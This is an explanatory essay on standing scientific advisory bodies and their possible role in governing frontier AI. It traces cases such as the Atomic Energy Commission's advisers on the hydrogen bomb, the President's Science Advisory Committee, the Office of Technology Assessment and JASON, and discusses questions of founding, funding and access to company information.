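# Standing scientific advisory bodies for frontier AI governance

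## What standing scientific advisory bodies are and why frontier AI raises the question

A standing scientific advisory body is a permanent panel of outside experts that gives technical advice but has no power to make decisions. Its client is the office, agency, legislature or group of states it advises. A client that commissions and pays for a particular study is that study's sponsor, so a body can have several sponsors in the same year. Several of the best-known American examples date from around 1960, when the government wanted independent scientists to look at missiles, warheads and reactors. Governments have recently started using such bodies for artificial intelligence.

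Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples for March 2025. All eight developers are companies. The older advisory bodies mostly dealt with technology that the state owned or had ordered, and much of their usefulness depended on that.

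### Regulators, evaluators, commissions and contractors

A regulator can grant or refuse licences and penalise companies that break its rules. A scientific advisory body has no such power, and its client can ignore its reports without breaking any rule. In the American debate over a federal AI law, even parties with very different interests leave binding decisions to government. The advocacy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, asked for mandatory standards on which a government authority has the last word. OpenAI, in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, wrote that democratic governments must determine the rules and safeguards. A scientific panel can inform those decisions, but if it starts making them, it is no longer an advisory body.

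An evaluator tests a model and reports a measurement, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. An adviser then tells the client how far to trust the measurement and what follows if it is right. The two jobs are easy to confuse in AI because there is so little testing to advise on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution, public or private, has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

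A temporary commission answers one request and disbands. Bommasani and Singer wrote for such a group, which began when Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three senior academics and policy experts for a report in September 2024. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final text that June. Nine months is quick, and nobody had to negotiate a charter or a permanent budget. But AI changed while they were writing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that published its *Preliminary Report* in July, reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A commission that has disbanded has no duty to revise its findings after such changes. A standing body can return to the question, but it must work fast enough for its updated answer to be useful.

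The research contractor is the hardest of the four to distinguish from an advisory body. The sponsor writes the question and buys a study, the contractor's own staff do the work, and the firm hopes for another contract. Members of an advisory panel usually earn their living elsewhere (those of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board normally served without pay, apart from travel costs), which should make it easier for them to give an unwelcome answer. But some panels also receive their money through a contract, so the form of payment isn't enough to tell the two apart. Better tests are who picks the experts and whether they can turn a question down.

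One advantage of a standing body is that it already exists when a question arises. In 1974 the head of the US Navy asked for a group that could give the service "independent and outside counsel" wherever science bore on its responsibilities, according to the National Academies' *Naval Studies Board*. The National Academies, the private institution that ran the board, now lists it as recently completed. "Permanent" therefore means only that the founders set no end date, and several of the bodies below have ended.

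### Five forms

The simplest arrangement is a board whose members are appointed by the institution it advises. According to the Defense Science Board's *History of the DSB*, the Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organisation of the US executive branch, recommended in the mid-1950s that the Pentagon's research chief appoint "a standing committee, reporting directly to him, of outstanding basic and applied scientists". The Defense Science Board first met in September 1956. It was less of an outside body than the recommendation suggests, because 18 of its first 25 members held their seats by virtue of already running another advisory panel, a federal science agency or the National Academy of Sciences. The board's *Innovative Solutions for National Security* described it as a discretionary board, meaning that no statute required the department to keep it, under the Federal Advisory Committee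 Act (FACA), the 1972 law that requires charters, balanced membership and open meetings, with exceptions.

The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced in January 2026 that Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved a merger of the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, which dates from 2016. It complained of an "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups". Whatever the merits of this merger, that is a real argument against standing bodies, because panels accumulate and each takes up time that officials could spend deciding. The two boards did overlap in their subjects, but they worked differently. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) describes an Innovation Board that brought in business and technology leaders and met in public, and a Science Board that mostly reported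 on specific departmental problems and met in private. The merged Science, Technology and Innovation Board seems to have met in private at least once. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* lists a three-day session in May 2026 that was closed to the public.

The Innovation Board also shows the limits of a body that has no power to decide. It proposed ethics principles for military AI, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them.

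JASON, a group of some 30 to 60 scientists, mostly academics and mostly physicists, has done studies for US agencies since 1960. Its members choose new members themselves, so the government doesn't decide who advises it. Agencies get JASON's advice through a contract with an outside institution. Members do most of the work together in the summer, and about half of it is classified.

A legislature can also write a committee into the law under which an agency licenses a technology. The US Congress did this for nuclear power in the late 1950s with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews reactor safety for the licensing agency. Officials cannot eliminate such a committee by issuing a memorandum that merges it into another, because Congress would have to change the law. The reactor committee is also the closest of the older American bodies to the AI case in one respect, which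 is that power companies own most of the plants it reviews.

Congress had its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, from the early 1970s until the mid-1990s. The office fits the definition loosely, because salaried analysts wrote its reports and outside experts sat on an advisory panel for each study. It served hundreds of members from opposing parties rather than a single secretary of defense, and Congress eventually stopped funding it.

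Finally, a group of states can create an assessment panel. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who first met in March 2026. They assess existing research and do not prescribe policy. The resolution confines this panel, the newest body in this list, to the non-military domain, whereas the Defense Science Board and JASON were created to address military questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate project that is easily confused with it. Bengio and 91 co-authors synthesised the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) under a mandate from the nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley. For that series, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an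 advisory panel. The project involves more governments' nominees than most standing bodies do, but it is a series of reports, whereas the UN panel is an institution with members and terms of office.

### Who owns the technology

In Cold War weapons work, the state owned the technology. Private firms built much of the hardware, but the government ordered and bought it, and decided who could know about it. This made an adviser's job simpler. A scientist with a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information, could in principle see whatever the government saw. If the advice persuaded the government, it could act by changing its own programme. In 2009 JASON reported to the US government, which owned the country's existing nuclear weapons, that the United States did not need a new generation of them.

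Companies hold the frontier AI models, the data and most of the experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributed 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 to the private sector. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so the figure is only a rough guide to the most capable systems. But the panel also found that a small number of private firms with massive computing resources dominate the frontier. Those firms are concentrated in the United States and China, where institutions produced 59 and 35 notable models that year, against 13 in the rest of the world. The panel added that many decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities are made inside the firms.

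A security clearance is not much help to an adviser on AI, because it gives access to government files, and the information the adviser wants is more often a trade secret, meaning valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects from misappropriation. Some laws require developers to disclose certain information, but the panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers also largely design the safety tests. The panel gives the example of a classifier, a small program that sorts its inputs into categories, which researchers can train on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if they get deeper access than companies normally give.

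The second difficulty is acting on the advice. A defence secretary who accepted a panel's finding about a missile could order a change to it, but a minister who accepts a finding about a company's model has to persuade the company to act or find a legal power to compel it. In many countries no such power exists yet.

ARI conceded that the frontier laboratories have deep technical expertise and that their perspective should inform federal rules, but insisted that firms that might gain from weak oversight must not write those rules. Weapons advisers also had conflicts of interest, and some worked for contractors. But a panel that excluded everyone with ties to AI developers would exclude many of the people who know how current systems behave.

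The state still holds secrets that matter. OpenAI, in arguing for a federal role, pointed out that the US government has access to classified intelligence that no private company can replicate. An adviser on misuse would therefore want to see both what the company knows about its model and what the government may know about how a hostile state intends to use such models. The state also buys AI services. Defense One reported that the Pentagon wants the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for them, and that this has caused friction with Anthropic. The Pentagon is a large customer, but more than a billion people use conversational AI each week, so it has less hold over its suppliers than a single customer once had.

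### The shortage of expertise

The present case for advisory bodies rests more on a shortage of technical expertise than on history. In July 2026 the UN panel reported that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or to participate meaningfully in governing them. It cited a UN trade and development report which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. In richer countries the problem is more one of staffing, and the panel wrote that most of their governments lack the technical staff they need to understand the technology as it changes.

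The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it based its claim about advanced economies on a 2024 article by Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi without testing governments one by one. Some of these governments have hired specialists since 2024, so the shortage may be less severe in a few countries than the panel described. It probably persists in most UN member states, because the computing power and evaluation skills remain where companies build the models.

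A government may not need an advisory panel, because it can also bring expertise inside the state. The UN panel's suggestions for building capacity include national and regional AI safety institutes and the secondment of technical staff to regulators. A panel is probably cheaper for a government that cannot hire such people full time, because a professor who would never join a ministry may give a panel several weeks a year, and small countries can share one body. A panel can also keep policymakers informed of how thin the evidence is, which helps with what the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma, in which they must act on thin evidence now or wait until it may be too late. But a panel does not by itself have access to information that developers keep private. If forty excellent scientists read only what developers publish, they will understand it better than the minister does but will still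 know no more than the public about what was left out.

The founders of such a body for frontier AI therefore have seven things to settle. They have to decide whom it advises, since a president, a parliament and a regulator need different things from scientists. They have to give it a legal basis and funding that will continue even when its advice is unwelcome. Its members have to understand the models without depending on the companies that make them. They also need access to secret information from states and companies, on terms that leave them free to publish. The founders have to decide who sets the questions and how to get answers before the decision is made. The body needs some influence over private companies that didn't ask for its advice. After a few years, the client or the public will also want to know whether the advice changed any decision, which is hard to establish.

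## Deciding whom the body advises

A panel can advise one executive office, several agencies, a legislature, or a wider public that may include many states. The choice affects how much secret information the members see, how soon anyone acts on their report, and who can close the panel down. The fullest records of such panels are American, and they begin with a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

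### One agency and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons development after the Second World War, had a General Advisory Committee of outside scientists from December 1946. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, the committee's job was to advise "on scientific and technical matters relating to materials production and research and development". The president appointed the members under a statute, but they advised the commission.

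In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and some other scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wanted to respond with the "Super", a hydrogen bomb in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to the Nuclear Museum, an earlier conference of weapons scientists had called the theoretical design workable on the whole, but did not estimate its cost or how long it would take. The commission now asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the bomb.

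The committee met on 29 and 30 October, with eight of its nine members present. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired. The members spoke with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's counsellor and an AEC intelligence officer. A panel without a government client could hardly have called in such people, and it probably would not have known enough about bomb design to ask them useful questions.

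In other respects the General Advisory Committee's report of 30 October 1949 favoured a larger weapons effort. It recommended urgent studies of how to make more fissionable material and faster work on tactical atomic weapons. On the Super, the members wrote that only an actual test could show whether a given design would work, and that many tests might be necessary. They still thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years", but none of them would endorse giving it high priority. Six signed an annex arguing that the United States should never produce a bomb that "might become a weapon of genocide", and that its atomic bombs were enough for reprisals. In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also opposed the weapon on ethical grounds, but they wanted the United States to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought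 existing instruments would probably detect any test that broke the pledge.

The technical estimate and the recommendation favored different decisions. Anyone who cared mainly about feasibility could read "better than even" as encouragement. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs complained to the defense secretary that the scientists had no jurisdiction over strategic policy. They had a point, given the wording of the committee's remit. But the commission had asked whether to start the project, and that question seems hard to answer without considering what the bomb was for.

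The commissioners would normally have decided such a matter themselves after consulting the Defense Department, but they thought the stakes too high and referred it to Truman in a memorandum that the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* reproduces. They attached their advisers' views and repeated the better-than-even estimate. Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended against developing the bomb at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, then develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department concurred.

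By then other people were also advising Truman. The memorandum warned him that members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had come back from the laboratories enthusiastic, and that several scientists "have become missionaries for the project". History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, pressing for a crash programme, and Truman complaining that the military was blitzing him into it, though he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome.

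On 31 January 1950, after a special committee of the National Security Council had reported, Truman wrote to Lilienthal. His letter, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, directed the Atomic Energy Commission to assess whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left it to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department. This was less than the all-out effort that the commission's General Advisory Committee had opposed. According to The New York Review of Books, Truman began that effort with a further secret order in early March.

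Herbert York, a physicist who later directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded after the government declassified the report that the advice had been basically correct. His article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, carries some weight because he had built such weapons himself. The committee had persuaded most of the agency it advised, but its advice failed in 1950 because the agency did not have the final decision. A panel that advises an agency can see the agency's secrets and get an answer within weeks, but its influence on the largest questions depends on how much the agency's superior listens to the agency.

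### The president's own advisers

Advising the president directly avoids that difficulty. In 1951 Truman set up a science advisory committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization, which met with him occasionally. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower moved it into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its first chairman, MIT president James Killian, was also Eisenhower's full-time science adviser.

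The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel described the arrangement soon after it ended. According to their *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, the committee had eighteen scientists and engineers, who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. Several hundred more sat on its specialised panels, and the science adviser's staff included about a dozen scientists. Their main purpose was to help the president and his budget office check the departments' sometimes self-serving proposals.

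Missile defence shows how well this could work. In late 1957 the Army wanted to upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to defend against ballistic missiles. Eisenhower consulted the committee and refused because the technology was inadequate. John F. Kennedy attacked the refusal during the 1960 campaign, but once he was in office his own science advisers quickly convinced him that Eisenhower had been right, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advice and Dissent*. Because the advisers did this in private, Kennedy could drop his campaign position without losing an argument in public.

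Lyndon Johnson resisted deploying a missile defense system until 1967. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, then brought the former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to the White House, and all of them except the serving research director, John Foster, argued against deployment. Johnson, facing an election and a Republican charge that he had neglected the country's defenses, went ahead with a "light" system against Chinese missiles. When McNamara announced it, he named seven scientists who opposed a heavy system against Soviet missiles but left out that six of them also opposed the light one.

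The client had quoted its advisers misleadingly, and their duty of confidentiality made it hard for them to correct the record, but some spoke out anyway. In March 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at the centre of the dispute, published an article in *Scientific American* summarising what they had worked on in the committee's panels (Garwin, *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*). A year later Bethe, Killian, York and another former science adviser testified against the system in the Senate.

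Richard Nixon announced a modified version, called Safeguard, on 14 March 1969, and his administration consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee three days later. Nearly all its members thought the deployment senseless. The administration asked them to keep that to themselves and offered the Senate one member willing to endorse a limited version. When senators asked David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, which independent scientists he had talked to, he named Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He also said he considered the deployment unwise. In 1970 Foster told the senators that a review committee had found that the equipment would do the job. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to deny that they had recommended any such thing. Goldberger called the system "spherically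 senseless", meaning senseless from any direction. Both men had chaired the science advisory committee's panel on strategic weapons.

The supersonic transport caused a second quarrel in the same years. Boeing was designing the passenger aircraft with federal money, and Nixon ordered two reviews of it when he took office. Garwin, who was also a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the outside panel. In March 1969 it told Nixon to end the development contracts and withdraw government support. Nixon decided in September to continue, and the White House kept Garwin's report secret. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He too had advised against the aircraft, but he now defended it, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier."

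Congressional committees invited Garwin, who had not volunteered, to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He told them that one supersonic transport would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the project, which ended four months later after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

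It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed. In 1969 Congress approved the money by a large margin, even though a damning review by officials was already public. The change came in 1970, when environmental groups made the aircraft an election issue. Primack and von Hippel plainly admire the dissenters, but they conclude in *The Supersonic Transport* that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities for the money, and that expert testimony made the case conclusive.

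Nixon announced in January 1973 that he was abolishing the committee, along with the science adviser's post and office, from 1 July. Congress could have objected to the reorganisation plan, and legislators had benefited from the dissent that came from the committee. But the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974) records that committees of both houses reviewed the plan briefly and took no further action.

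The motive for removing the entire structure is still open to argument. In March 1975 Vice President Nelson Rockefeller sent President Gerald Ford a memorandum on restoring science advice, *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus in the Executive Office* (White House, 1975). In it he blamed the science adviser's office more than the committee, complaining that instead of advising the president the office "often became his critic". He also wrote that the departments had acquired their own scientists and that the office had never fitted into the way the White House made policy. These last two reasons are plausible, since the office's influence had been falling since the late 1960s, but they would explain a smaller office better than the removal of the entire structure. Rockefeller assured Ford that scientists now agreed that such a body should serve the president and not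 act as "public advocates". He may have overstated their agreement, since he was trying to persuade Ford to accept the idea.

### Congress as the client

Those quarrels helped persuade Congress that it needed scientists of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* traces the office's origins to the disputes over missile defence and the supersonic transport, and to legislators' wider struggle to oversee a growing science budget with much less expertise than the executive had. Nixon signed the law creating the office in October 1972, three months before he announced the end of his own committee.

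Six senators and six representatives formed the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment, and a separate advisory council consisted mainly of scientists. Congressional committees requested every project, so at least one group of legislators had wanted each report. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* explains that the office released each finished report to Congress and the public at the same time. Nobody could therefore withhold a finished report from the public, as the White House had withheld Garwin's.

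By 1995 the office had a budget of $22 million and about 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, and had produced nearly 750 publications, or more than thirty a year. The Scientist put the total nearer 800. They covered subjects from energy and medicine to space and agriculture. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account of its work, claimed that its analysis was deeper and more technical than that of the other congressional agencies. Those agencies had different jobs. The General Accounting Office (GAO) mostly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service answered members' questions quickly.

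A new Republican majority had pledged to cut the legislature's staff. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. The office accounted for less than 1% of that budget, so closing it could provide only about a ninth of the saving. It closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that authorised it, so the office still legally exists but has no funding.

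Any explanation of why a body that served both parties had so few effective defenders is partly guesswork. A president would notice the loss of a science adviser, but probably very few of the hundreds of legislators who had some use for the office depended on it from week to week. A report on a technology also seldom arrives in the same month as a relevant vote. Cutting the office also let members show voters that they were reducing spending on themselves.

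Replacing the Office of Technology Assessment took a long time. The head of the GAO, whose staff had fallen from at least 5,300 to 3,500, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that his agency lacked the expertise for most of the high-technology reports. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counted 16 technology assessments by the GAO from 2002 to 2019. That total is not quite comparable with the older office's, which included background papers, but the drop is very large. In 2019 the GAO opened a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. A study requested by Congress then recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. According to the Congressional Research Service, the study did not evaluate reviving the old office because Congress had already spent years building capacity at the GAO.

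### Several agencies, many states and the public

A body can also work for whichever agencies ask it. The National Academy of Sciences has done so since 1863, when its charter obliged it to investigate and report on any scientific subject when any government department asked. In the early 1970s, more than 6,000 scientists and engineers sat part-time on nearly a thousand of its committees. The arrangement survives changes of government because no single department can end it. JASON had the same protection on a smaller scale, so it could keep working after it lost its Pentagon contract.

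Such a body has no client who reads everything, because each agency reads the study it paid for. In 1960 NASA advised the designers of a supersonic transport to consider noise early. A few years later the Federal Aviation Administration, which was then running the project, chose the louder of two competing engines. Primack and von Hippel conclude in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that "while committees come and go, the problems remain." Quality also varies with the sponsor. Some of the Academy's panels were thoughtful and independent, but industry dominated others. In 1971, after a misleading report on damage from sonic booms, the Academy set up a special committee to review potentially controversial reports before their release.

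A group of states gives a panel a different kind of authority. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and proposes reserving seats for allied governments. The UN's scientific panel on AI avoids that objection because its mandate comes from the General Assembly. But the Assembly has no intelligence files to show the panel and no laboratory for it to inspect, and a government is unlikely to share secrets with a panel that reports to every other government. Members may also find that no one in particular is responsible for acting on a report addressed to everyone.

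Scientists can advise the public directly, without working through a government. William Shurcliff, who helped administer an electron accelerator run by Harvard and MIT and had once assisted the government's wartime science chief, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 with the Harvard biologist John Edsall. He ran it from his house in the evenings, and its membership grew to some 4,000. Primack and von Hippel thought him perhaps the most effective of the scientists who fought the supersonic aircraft. He had no access to secret reports and did not need any, because the booms and the costs were matters of public record. An outsider would find it harder to learn how an unreleased AI model behaves.

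### The single-customer argument

The preference for one powerful client rests on an argument about technologies with a single customer. If one government office is the only buyer of a weapon, no other customer's experience can show whether it works, and the supplier's account is unreliable, so the office needs independent advice. It can also act on that advice, because the project stops if the office withdraws. Scientists then have a reason to give up their time, since a good report might change or cancel the weapon, and the office has a reason to show them its secrets, since it pays for a bad purchase. But the same office can dismiss the scientists, which ends the panel if nobody else wants their advice.

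The history supports most of this, but a government does not always want to find out whether a product works, even when it needs to know. Some of its offices may want the product whatever its faults. The FAA was supposed to oversee the supersonic transport, but it relaxed the specifications each time Boeing missed them, and Boeing's home-state senators protected the project's funding. On missile defence, Primack and von Hippel judged that the Nixon administration would rather give up the scientists' advice than the support it could get by citing their names.

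The argument also conflates being the only buyer of a technology, which lets an office act on advice about it, with being the only buyer of the advice, which lets an office end the advice. In 1949 the government held both positions, since it was the only American customer for a hydrogen bomb and the AEC was the committee's only formal client. Congress was the only buyer of the Office of Technology Assessment's work but bought hardly any of the technologies in its reports. JASON had the most favourable combination, because the government was the sole customer for nuclear warheads and could act on JASON's findings, while several agencies paid for the studies.

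A frontier AI panel with one government client would be in the least favourable position. The client could close the panel but could not stop a model by declining to buy it, because the developer has many other customers. The client would also have little to show its advisers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies now grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

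The government still needs advice, though for a different reason. It is responsible for the people a model affects, whether or not it buys anything. Customers can find out whether a model is useful to them, but they are much less likely to find out what it does to people who never bought it. Supersonic flight raised the same problem, because its sonic booms affected the people under the flight path. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them, and more than 15,000 people had complained. Airlines could not have learned this from their sales figures.

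### Other sources of leverage, and the case for several clients

Defenders of a single government client can reply that governments can regulate as well as buy. The US government ended the American supersonic transport by withdrawing its funding, but it could not do the same to Concorde, the British and French rival, so it used a rule instead. In 1972, according to Primack and von Hippel, the FAA prohibited commercial jets from producing sonic booms over land, and that kind of rule applies no matter who paid for the aircraft. Legislators could do something similar for AI, though a model's capacity to deceive is far harder to measure than a sonic boom, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of frontier assessment.

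Procurement is the mildest of these powers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies keep models without a recognised safety evaluation off government systems, and refuse to buy products that rely on them for sensitive work. This would give a panel's advice on evaluation some commercial force. But a developer that disliked the terms could forgo government contracts and sell the same model to everyone else, so that force depends on how much the contracts are worth.

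A law could cover every release. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, should eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend precautions but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in limiting the centre's power. Its scheme would give the government and its advisers much of the information that a sole customer used to have, but leave the decision with the company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body that would test models for up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Either his scheme or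 a licensing requirement would come closer to the power of a sole customer.

If any of these powers becomes law, the panel's most useful client will be the office that holds it. Nobody yet knows which office that will be, and a founder who picks one too early may end up with a panel like the AEC committee, which persuaded people who could not make the decision. This is a good reason to let a panel serve several clients from the start. Another is that when one client rejects unwelcome advice, the panel can still give it to the others. When Nixon shelved Garwin's report, Congress was interested in it but had no right to see it, and Garwin's testimony looked like disloyalty. If Congress had also been a client, answering its questions would have been part of the job.

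Advising several clients makes candour harder. Eisenhower and Kennedy let scientists talk them out of plans partly because the conversations were private, and a president who knows that the same panel reports to his opponents will share less with it. The panel would also have several sets of deadlines to meet, and each office might feel less strongly that the panel is its own. A workable compromise would give the panel one principal client for secret work and let a legislature and other agencies commission unclassified studies from it.

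Having many clients protects an advisory panel only if they fund it separately. The Office of Technology Assessment served hundreds of legislators from both parties and both chambers, but its funding came from a single budget line, and Congress closed the office by cutting it.

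## Founding and paying for the body

An American panel can start with a department's order, an act of Congress or a contract with a private institution. This choice largely determines who can end the panel and how much warning its members get. It also affects how much the public can see, because the openness rules in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 cover some panels and perhaps not others. A federal court was considering that question in late 2026.

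### A committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act

A federal department normally sets up a board of outside advisers under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Congress passed the Act partly to keep informal groups of advisers from gaining one-sided influence over federal policy. The *Complaint* (2026) that the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO filed against the Pentagon in November sets out the Act's main duties. A federal advisory committee with any members from outside the government needs a charter, a defined structure and purpose, open meetings and records, and a fairly balanced membership.

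A department can close a FACA committee's meeting if the law allows it and the department gives its reasons in writing, so the committee can do classified work. The Department of Defense still had to announce in advance the dates and address of the closed session that its new Science, Technology and Innovation Board scheduled for May 2026.

A charter lasts two years, after which the department must renew it or let the committee lapse. Officials can therefore regularly reconsider whether they still need a board, and they often keep it. The Department of Defense renewed the Defense Science Board's charter in 2024, and the Army and the Air Force kept their own science boards in May 2026.

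A renewed charter does little to protect an advisory committee. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a 45-day review of the Pentagon's advisory committees. His memorandum, *Review of Department of Defense Advisory Committees* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2025), described the committees' role in shaping policy as important and continuing. Ten months later, Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board without needing a vote in Congress.

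The replacement board has the same weakness. The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) relies on the secretary's authority under FACA, so a future secretary could end the board as quickly as Hegseth ended its predecessors. That authority also makes this the fastest way to found a body openly. Hegseth approved the merger on 29 January, and the Department of Defense published the notice establishing the new board three weeks later. The Department of War reports that a second round of appointments brought the total to 33. A department that already knew whom it wanted to appoint could have an AI panel working within about four months.

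Federal bodies that worked on AI did badly in these two years. The merger ended the Innovation Board, which had proposed the Pentagon's ethics principles for AI, as a separate body. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models and was not an advisory panel, had no statute behind it either. The economist Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses it as his example of how fragile bodies inside government are. He writes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the government dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years. Two cases under one administration are weak evidence, but both bodies depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the executive branch.

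### A statute

A panel usually takes far longer to end if Congress has written it into law, as it did with the reactor safeguards committee. It usually takes far longer to found, too, because both chambers have to pass the law. Legislators also have to agree on the details in advance, and because AI changes so fast, they may lock in the wrong ones.

Creating a panel by statute does not by itself exempt it from FACA. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, did much of its work in secret until the privacy group EPIC sued it in 2019. In June 2020, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings and regularly publish its records (EPIC, 2020). EPIC had already won a ruling that the Freedom of Information Act also applied, and McFadden held that Congress could impose both laws' duties on one body. Founders who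 want a statutory AI panel to work mostly in private should therefore have an exemption written into the law, because a court might not infer one.

The law that creates a panel also cannot guarantee its funding for the next year, as the closing of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. The law protects the panel from a hostile secretary, but an appropriations committee that opposes it can still close it within a single budget cycle.

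### A contract through a non-profit

JASON has relied on a contract. In the 2010s the Office of the Secretary of Defense held an agreement with MITRE, a non-profit that manages research for the government, and MITRE handled JASON's administration. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019), based on an official's explanation, that the agreement ran for five years and did not itself pay for any studies. Agencies bought those with task orders, small contracts placed under the larger one. Any federal agency that wanted JASON's advice could in principle open another task order. Clients included the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Census Bureau, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads.

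This was convenient, but all the agencies depended on an agreement that only one of them had signed. The agreement was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The Pentagon had begun replacing it the previous November, asked for bids, and planned to name the winner in mid-March. On 28 March the Pentagon cancelled the competition. It offered to pay for a single study under an ordinary contract, which other agencies could not have used. Within days no client could order work from JASON, while the NNSA had studies under way.

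The Pentagon said the decision made economic sense. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* put the group's cost at about $7 million a year and calculated that the Pentagon spent that much every six minutes, so saving money seems an unlikely motive. The official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason, and the Pentagon's research office refused to discuss it. That office had taken on JASON after the group lost an earlier sponsor, the research agency DARPA, in 2002.

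The NNSA stepped in on 25 April, saying that a gap in coverage could harm studies that it and other agencies needed. On 3 May a bipartisan group of senators and representatives sent the Pentagon a letter, quoted by FAS, asking it to find JASON a long-term home. In June the NNSA awarded a contract, which Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* values at $5 million. The contract covered three studies, including a classified one on how the plutonium cores of warheads age. Early in 2020 the NNSA extended it for up to a year because the Pentagon had still not restored the old arrangement.

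By then Congress had directed the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2020, to make a new arrangement with JASON along the lines of the earlier contracts. According to FAS, Congress expected the acquisition office to manage the contract instead of the research office that had let it lapse. The Pentagon then asked for no money for JASON in the following year's budget, so Congress had to deal with the funding separately. The House added $3 million for overheads, and the defence bill for 2021 authorised it, as FAS (2020) reported that December.

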